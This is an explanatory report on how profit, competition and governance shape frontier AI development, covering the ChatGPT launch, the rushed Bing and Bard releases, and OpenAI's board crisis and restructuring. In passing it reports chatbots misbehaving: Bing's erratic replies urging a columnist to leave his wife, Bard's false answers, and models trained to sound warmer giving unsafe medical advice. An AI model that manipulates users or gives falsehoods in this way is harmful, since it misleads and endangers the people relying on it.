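# How profit and competition drive AI development without a single decision

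## How AI developers earn money and who decides what

The kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind ChatGPT and Claude is a commercial product made by a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. These companies make models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large numbers of examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. A company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far is called a frontier developer.

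By early 2026 at least 700 million people used the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries. This growth came from separate choices by developers, investors, customers and governments, most of them made for ordinary commercial reasons, and no single body ordered it. Whether such choices can together create a danger that nobody chose, and whether anyone can now decide to slow down, depends first on how the business works.

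### From funding to revenue

A developer needs money long before it has anything to sell. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Founders decide how much money to seek and what to promise investors, who decide whether to believe them. Early on, investors care more about growth than profit. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) note in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that Uber ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. This patience is temporary because OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that public shareholders will want rising earnings and wider margins.

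Investing in an AI company does not always bring voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes an unusual division of power. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. One special share, which the seven founders will hold together, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Strategic business partners' shares carry no votes. The company must by law balance its shareholders' profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects.

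Executives also negotiate with cloud providers for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run the models. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years before it knows how much its customers will use, so executives have to guess. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with about half of that due through 2030. Many of these costs are fixed while income depends on use, so slower growth than expected could leave Anthropic short of cash, a risk in the filing that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights. Several of the cloud providers sell AI models of their own, so they weigh gaining a large customer against helping a rival.

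Once the chips are running, the developer can begin pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The developer's research leaders choose the size of the run, and the chips they assign to it cannot also serve customers or test for dangers. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that in a sample week in July 2026 Anthropic gave safety 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development. Anthropic has also delayed training one powerful model over security concerns.

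Further training turns the raw model into something people will pay for. Engineers reward answers that human raters prefer or, in areas such as mathematics and coding, answers that a program can check. The reward is a proxy, a measurable signal that only partly matches what the developers want. Staff choose these signals with customers' preferences in mind.

The developer's staff, sometimes with outsiders, then test the model for dangerous abilities and try to get around its safeguards, and management decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic describes these decisions as judgement calls that it may get wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are policies on the safeguards they will have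 in place before they train or release more dangerous models. Most such measures were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few governments had begun to write some into law.

A company may use a model in its own work before outsiders see it, a practice called internal deployment. This decision is almost entirely private, with managers weighing faster work against the risk of a fault spreading through the company's own systems. At Anthropic, for example, Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the codebase in September 2026.

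The developer then releases the model as a chat product for the public or as a service that other companies build into their own software. The timing depends heavily on rivals. Anthropic tells investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, and the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. These few buyers therefore have real influence over what the company builds.

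An AI developer can lose money in a year even when its existing model has earned more than it cost to train. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes a simplified example from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a company spends $100 million on training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. If the company also spends $1 billion in 2024 on training a successor, its accounts for that year show a loss of $800 million.

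Sevilla and colleagues tried to check this against a real model, OpenAI's GPT-5, using press reports and their own estimates. They counted everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and the compute for serving users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. GPT-5 might have earned back that $5 billion with more time, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months, and OpenAI replaced it after four.

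One product cycle at one company is weak evidence, and the figures have since improved elsewhere. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. Even a model that loses money can be a sensible investment, because it attracts customers and helps the company raise funds for the next one. This also makes it hard to stop, since a developer that skips a generation still has to pay for compute but loses its best argument for attracting investors.

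### Harm that falls on others

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action causes for people other than the one who acts. AI has many beneficial externalities, such as a medical discovery that helps patients who never paid for a subscription. Harmful externalities matter more for the speed of AI development. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim bears the harm and may never have been a customer, so the product's price does not include that harm.

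Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $100 million in lost profit and prevent harm with an expected cost of $1 billion. If the developer bears 5% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the extra month saves it only $50 million, so it releases the system without the extra testing. The month would have been worth $900 million to everyone together, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting. In general, a developer that bears a share *s* of an expected harm *H* will pay for a precaution costing *C* only if *s* × *H* is greater than *C*, while the public is better off whenever *H* is greater than *C*.

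AI developers bear some of the cost of the harm their models cause. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic acknowledges people could sue it over such harm. But harms are often hard to trace to a design choice, and responsibility is divided among the developer, the company that built the application and the user. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the largest disasters count for less in its financial decisions than they should. Developers also impose risks on one another. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* includes Anthropic's warning that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation affecting the whole industry.

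### Races and the prisoner's dilemma

Externalities would exist even if only one company developed AI. Competition adds another problem, which economists usually explain with a story about two prisoners. The police question two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess and serve five years, although they would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

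Two developers might each have to choose between releasing immediately and testing for three more months. Each would most like to release while the other waits and least like to wait while the other releases. Both would rather wait together than release immediately together. But releasing immediately is better for each developer whatever the other does, so if neither can bind the other, both release immediately. This is a race in the strict sense, a contest in which being first brings an advantage, so each developer goes faster than they would all choose if they decided together.

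Whether real developers have these preferences is an empirical question, and formal race models give different results when the payoffs change. Bengio and colleagues write that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that delaying a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful rivals. They see a similar trade-off between countries, whose governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important. If a model leads for only three or four months, as in the GPT-5 figures, three months of extra testing would use up most of that lead.

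*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study recruited 272 specialists in AI risk, and the panel rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments add no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective measures, their estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the study.

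These percentages should be read with caution. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, but it could also mean a financial loss above $100 billion, a fraction of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on compute. The experts were not proven forecasters, some had nominated themselves, and each rated only risks in fields they knew. When the whole panel picked their three greatest worries from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. One plausible explanation is that experts see the race mainly as a cause of other harms and name those harms instead.

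### What would count as a decision

A decision point is a moment when an identified body with the power to stop AI development considers its whole course and makes a choice. Most of the choices described so far do not meet this definition. A manager who approves releases can block a model, but is deciding only about that model. An investor who refuses to fund development does not stop it if another investor provides the money. The Delphi panel considered the whole field but had no power over it.

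A developer's board could decide whether to keep building more capable models, but only for that company. A legislature could vote to limit training within its territory, and an agreement among the countries that host frontier developers would reach furthest. Anthropic's trust chooses most of its board, and four of the seven founders can settle an ordinary shareholder vote, so there are people who could stop the company. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not deliberately slow development of the most capable models unless the rest of the industry does too.

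### Three claims and the case against them

The idea that profit and competition drive AI development without a single decision contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

1. Competition makes developers go faster than they would jointly choose. Launches that move forward when a rival launches would support this. If developers would keep the same pace with no rivals at all, it is wrong.
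2. Use of a product raises its capability and entrenches the leader. For this to hold, customers must supply something that a newcomer cannot easily get elsewhere. GPT-5's short reign is a first piece of evidence against it.
3. Steps that are each reasonable can add up to a harm nobody chose. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such harms systemic: they arise as AI becomes part of economic and political life, they need no single system to misbehave, and responsibility for them spreads across many actors. Racing would make them more likely, but they could also come about slowly and without a race.

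There is a good case that the lack of a single decision about AI is not in itself a problem. Dispersed decisions are normal for any technology. Nobody voted on whether the world should have electricity or cars, and societies dealt with the dangers as they appeared. A central decider can also choose badly, and Bengio and colleagues note that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Nor is the gap between those who cause a risk and those who suffer it unique to AI. Saeri and colleagues found that experts consider users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks and place most of the responsibility on developers and governments, but Saeri and colleagues note the same pattern in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. In those industries, compulsory standards, enforcement and liability close much of the gap. They judge that comparable arrangements for AI are only beginning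 or do not exist, so the comparison is reassuring only if those arrangements arrive in time.

Buyers may also do some of the regulators' work. Amodei has argued that safety and commercial success go together because businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). A bank that loses money through a chatbot's mistakes will look for another supplier. This pressure works best when a fault harms the buyer and the buyer can see it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a customer comparing products by those scores would have had no reason to avoid them.

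## ChatGPT's release and the rush to match it

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 is a good test of whether competition makes developers move faster than they would jointly choose. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each held back a language model from release in the years before the launch, but all three had a chatbot in public use within four months of it.

### Models that developers held back

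In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with a page or more of mostly coherent prose. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version because, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people might use the full one to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. It then released larger versions in steps over nine months, a method it called staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019), the gaps between versions gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits.

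OpenAI admitted at the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and they soon did. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated it in August 2019. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated it, some of which also chose a staged release. OpenAI's six-month review adds that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, GROVER, and kept its larger versions private. So restraint spread too, at least among researchers with little money at stake. By the time OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, larger models were already public and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented some harm or none, but OpenAI risked little by waiting because it had no GPT-2 customers to lose.

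Google had developed a conversational model, LaMDA, but kept it mostly inside the company, partly to protect its business. After ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the company moved more conservatively than a small startup because wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, reports that ethical worries also played a part. Bureaucracy was another factor, as Google's own engineers could find it hard to get access to its most advanced models.

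Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2026 interview reported by NDTV that the company had feared setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He thinks that the world probably "gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. This is a favourable account of his own company, but the loss he describes is real, and Anthropic stopped holding Claude back when a rival launched.

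### A two-week launch

In autumn 2022, OpenAI shelved its chatbot to work on tools for particular fields, according to a Forbes report quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleagues changed their minds in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had drawn wide attention to AI.

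Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a different reason. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with the more capable model GPT-4. But in mid-November 2022 the officials heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot, and Altman told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. The Verge (2024) reports that John Schulman, a co-founder, made the final decision with two weeks of November left, after which the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Both accounts can be true if Altman demanded speed and Schulman set the date. Much of the system already existed, so the team spent the two weeks releasing it rather than building it from scratch.

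If the Reuters account is right, Anthropic held Claude back to avoid a race, and this helped to start one. OpenAI could hear that Claude existed, but Anthropic's private decision gave OpenAI no reason to wait.

OpenAI's board had the authority to stop ChatGPT's launch, but it did not make the decision to launch. Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued the company, called former directors as witnesses in a trial in May 2026. Helen Toner testified that OpenAI had not told directors about the launch and that they learned of it on social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" afterwards about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of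 Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence carries less weight on its own, but it agrees with Toner's.

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to attract much attention. The company's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, as Business Insider reports. Some employees in safety roles did not notice the launch, according to a report in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. Others bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Some estimates put it at 100 million by January 2023, which MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) says may have made it the fastest-growing internet service ever. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users in November 2025.

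### The replies from Google and Microsoft

In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved teams from across the company onto AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, and that Meta employees circulated memos asking their company for faster approvals.

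Insurance Journal reports that Google scores products on several measures before release. At a meeting that December, Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance, told reviewers that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a head start. It was already adding OpenAI's models to its search engine, Bing, when OpenAI told it about ChatGPT a few weeks before the release. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft launched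 it in February 2023 anyway. The chatbot made factual errors, and some long conversations became erratic. In the best-known one, it wrote that it loved the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot's responses.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in the same week as the new Bing. *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023) describes an advertisement in which a user asks Bard for discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of planets outside the solar system. According to The Conversation, an older instrument, the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope, had taken them. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9% on 8 February, cutting its market value by about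 $100 billion.

In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger mention two possible reasons for the fall besides Bard's error: a company event that failed to impress and a fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. That fear would push Google to release sooner, even though a dislike of errors would give it reason to test for longer. Google opened Bard to the public the following month.

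### Reviewers whom managers overruled

Google's employees had tested Bard before that release, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who had found that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

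Gennai disputes part of this. By her account, she added further risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. That group approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some Google staff believed the company had done enough checks and Bard was safer than its competitors. A manager may reasonably overrule a reviewer, since a reviewer's job is to find problems. Google's discussion of lower thresholds three months earlier, soon after a rival's success, is stronger evidence of competitive pressure.

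Microsoft employees raised concerns about a planned chatbot before ChatGPT existed. Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* quotes a New York Times report that ethicists and other employees did so ten months before Google's reviewers tried to stop Bard. Those concerns would date to around May 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose review process dates to 2021 according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). Yet Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation described in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. ChatGPT was released only a month before the end of that year, so the test was probably not a response to it.

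A similar allegation against OpenAI has weaker support. Musk's lawyers claimed at the 2026 trial that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the expert witness who discussed the claim was only assuming it was true.

### The call for a pause

In late March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers, including Musk, signed an open letter about AI development. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* quotes the letter's description of developers as "locked in an out-of-control race". The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly.

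No leading developer announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. On the day the letter drew wide coverage, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reported that the largest companies were concentrating on speed. Within months, Musk launched his own frontier developer, xAI. Signing the letter took a person little effort, but a company that stopped alone would have given its rivals six months to gain on it, and the letter included no way to hold every company to a pause. The letter may still have affected the debate. *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* (Federation of American Scientists) observes that nearly everyone in the argument, for or against a pause, agreed that it was important to assess risks before deployment.

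### OpenAI's own code red

In December 2025, three years after Google's emergency, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because Google's Gemini had passed ChatGPT on important benchmarks. He moved resources away from planned products to respond. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati report in *How OpenAI’s Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that ChatGPT usage had previously surged after every big upgrade to the underlying model, but some staff had noticed a troubling change in how people responded to improvements.

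OpenAI then came under pressure from Anthropic. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* describes how OpenAI began to wind down its video app, Sora, and its Atlas browser in 2026 and put more people and money into coding. OpenAI had once forced its rivals to hurry, and now it had to hurry too, despite having hundreds of millions of users. Its position resembled Google's in 2022, but Google loosened its reviews, while the known harm from OpenAI's code red was to its other products.

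### The case for releasing early

OpenAI defends early release with an argument known as iterative deployment. On this view, developers cannot foresee every way people will use or misuse a model, so some faults appear only in public, and it is better to find them while models are weak and mistakes do less harm. Gradual releases also give schools, employers and lawmakers time to adjust, whereas a laboratory that worked in secret for years might surprise everyone with something far more powerful. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, made the practical point in February 2023: "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that companies should keep products in the laboratory until they have made them safe.

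ChatGPT's release gives this defence some support. Bing's strange conversations became public within days, and Microsoft could restrict the chatbot quickly. Politicians also began to pay attention, and Altman testified before the US Senate in May 2023. If OpenAI had kept its chatbot private until it was much more capable, that attention might have come later and with more at stake.

The pace of public exposure to AI was much harder to control than the argument for gradual release assumes. OpenAI wanted to "drip feed" awareness of AI to the public and learn how people used it, as Capital Brief describes, but in five days ChatGPT had ten times as many users as the highest employee guess for the first week. GPT-2's staged release had left months for study between versions. After ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot followed in about ten weeks and GPT-4 in less than four months, too soon for most schools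 or legislatures to change their rules. Google also didn't need a public release to discover Bard's worst faults, because its own staff had already reported them.

The argument for iterative deployment also leaves out the effect of each release on other companies' schedules. If a release makes rivals hurry, society gets its warning earlier but has less time to use it before stronger models arrive. Nobody has measured whether ChatGPT's release gained the public time overall.

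### What competition changed

Much of this would probably have happened anyway. OpenAI was considering a chatbot for March 2023, so the rush brought ChatGPT forward by about four months at most, and GPT-4 still came out that March. Microsoft was already building its Bing chatbot and had received warnings about it. Meta had released a text generator, Galactica, and withdrawn it for inaccuracy shortly before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI also had to impress investors, whatever its rivals did.

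ChatGPT's success also showed how much demand there was for chatbots. Even without competitors, Google would have learned that 100 million people wanted one, and might have released LaMDA sooner as a result. But it would have had less reason to rush its internal reviews, because waiting another month would not have lost it customers. Competition therefore best explains the shorter reviews and lower thresholds at Google. It also explains the timing of Claude's release, because Amodei has said that Anthropic felt free to launch once the arms race had begun. It explains the timing of ChatGPT's own release only if the Reuters sources are right about the rumours.

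A faster pace is not always worse. Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager who had worked on its chatbot, saw positive changes from the code red. Competition has not ended all restraint, either. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. The events of 2022 count as a race in the strict sense only if the companies would have preferred that everyone wait. Amodei's account suggests that Anthropic did, and Google's earlier caution suggests that it was at least content to wait. There is no comparable evidence for OpenAI, whose staff thought they were releasing a minor research preview.

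## OpenAI's change from charity to investor-backed company

The OpenAI directors who learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media sat on the board of a charity. That board controlled the company that made ChatGPT and could dismiss its chief executive. It dismissed him a year after the launch, but he was back within days. By then OpenAI depended on outsiders for money and compute and on its staff to do the work, and the board could not make either group stay.

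### A non-profit laboratory

When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, it gave two reasons for being a non-profit. Nobody could predict when AI would reach human level, and the founders wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests when that happened. They also thought researchers "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" could focus better on benefiting people. Shareholders in an ordinary company would have had a claim on the results. Donors pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

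OpenAI's founders soon wanted far more compute than they had planned for. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that he and Musk agreed on the need for more money after an OpenAI system beat top players at the video game Dota 2, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But they disagreed about who would control a profit-making OpenAI. By Altman's account, Musk at first wanted total control and suggested taking 90% of the shares. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Musk also tried repeatedly to have his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI. The other founders refused, and Musk left the board in February 2018. He had been the main donor, giving about $38 million, so his departure worsened the shortage of money.

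### The promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It feared that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Typically, it would do so if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

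This promise was a serious answer to the prisoner's dilemma, because a race between two developers ends if one joins the other. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, so a management that distrusted every rival would never have to step aside. OpenAI could have named an outside judge or sought a matching promise from Google. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, because it believed safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence, so OpenAI had a reason to keep racing until it judged that a rival qualified.

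Altman's newer statement, *Our principles* (2026), omits the promise. He expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious safety problems together before going further. Euronews (2026) interpreted the omission as the end of the promise. But OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter, and in 2025 it agreed with California's attorney general to publish it, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds.

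### Profits with a limit

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the charity's control (OpenAI, 2019). It said that the most impressive AI systems used the most compute and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

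OpenAI later argued that the cap also served safety, because without a limit on returns the company might chase profit so hard that it released something catastrophically dangerous. But with the cap set at 100 times the original investment, investors have the same reason to want growth as any other shareholder until their returns reach that limit.

Formally, the investors gained a claim on profits but no control. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But a company that needs several rounds of funding also has to satisfy the investors it hopes will fund the next one.

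Microsoft became the most important of these investors, partly because of competition. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, testified that Google's progress seemed to be leaving Microsoft behind and that Microsoft wanted insight into AI. By March 2024, Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Altman testified that if OpenAI held back research for safety reasons, Microsoft could not sell it either. Microsoft nevertheless supplied much of the money and compute that OpenAI needed to train its next model.

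### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In their announcement (OpenAI, 2023), they said they had removed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job.

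In testimony at the 2026 trial, Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he regretted what he called misunderstandings.

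After Altman's dismissal, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed him openly, and Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America reports. Even Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and he later testified that he did so to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board.

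The board had the legal right to fire Altman. It controlled the company's name, models and contracts, but it could not make the people capable of building the next model stay, and Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's two best-known leaders. The 2019 structure also weakened the board's position. OpenAI had created shares partly to attract employees, and those shares gave employees a financial reason to oppose anything that might ruin the company. Many may also have trusted Altman, or resented a decision that nobody had properly explained to them.

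The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the board's removal of Altman, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the board acted because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their powers but had given key people no warning and Altman no chance to respond. A committee of the new board commissioned the review after Altman's return, and OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODA Loop (2024), so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. A loss of trust can still affect safety, because a board that cannot rely on what managers tell it cannot judge whether a model is safe to release.

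The firing of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a frontier developer. Directors who presented clear evidence of danger, and prepared staff and partners for their decision, might have kept more support. But directors who tried to halt development would probably face even more resistance, because a halt would directly reduce the value of investors' and employees' shares, whereas replacing a chief executive need not cost them anything in the long run.

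### The charity becomes a shareholder

OpenAI next proposed to end the charity's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, persuaded it to keep the charity in charge (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In October 2025 the business became, like Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a public benefit. OpenAI again gave the need for capital as a reason for the change.

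The charity, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Investors' profits are no longer capped. If OpenAI does moderately well, the foundation probably gains from this exchange, because it now owns a share of the company's value from the first dollar. If OpenAI becomes vastly more valuable, investors keep gains that would once have gone to the charity. The foundation will receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would reduce this loss.

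Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032 and gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. The deal also lifted restrictions on how OpenAI could raise money.

The foundation kept considerable power over the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the foundation's consent to change the mission, sell most of the business or create other shares that can vote for directors. On safety questions, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. California must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control.

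These powers are more explicit than anything the 2023 board had, but the foundation's board and the company's board are not very independent of each other. At the start, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the foundation's board. The critic Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory" because the foundation had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter testified in 2026 that he had not seen OpenAI put profit before safety. An order to hold back a single model would still be easier to enforce than the removal of a popular chief executive, because employees could keep their jobs and their leader.

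### Did the mission need the money?

OpenAI's defenders argue that it could not have pursued its mission without investors. At the trial, OpenAI used recorded testimony from McCauley and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, to show that its leaders believed they needed massive outside investment (The American Bazaar, 2026). McCauley's view carries some weight because she had voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever, who had also voted to dismiss him, said that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). The charity also became one of the richest in the world.

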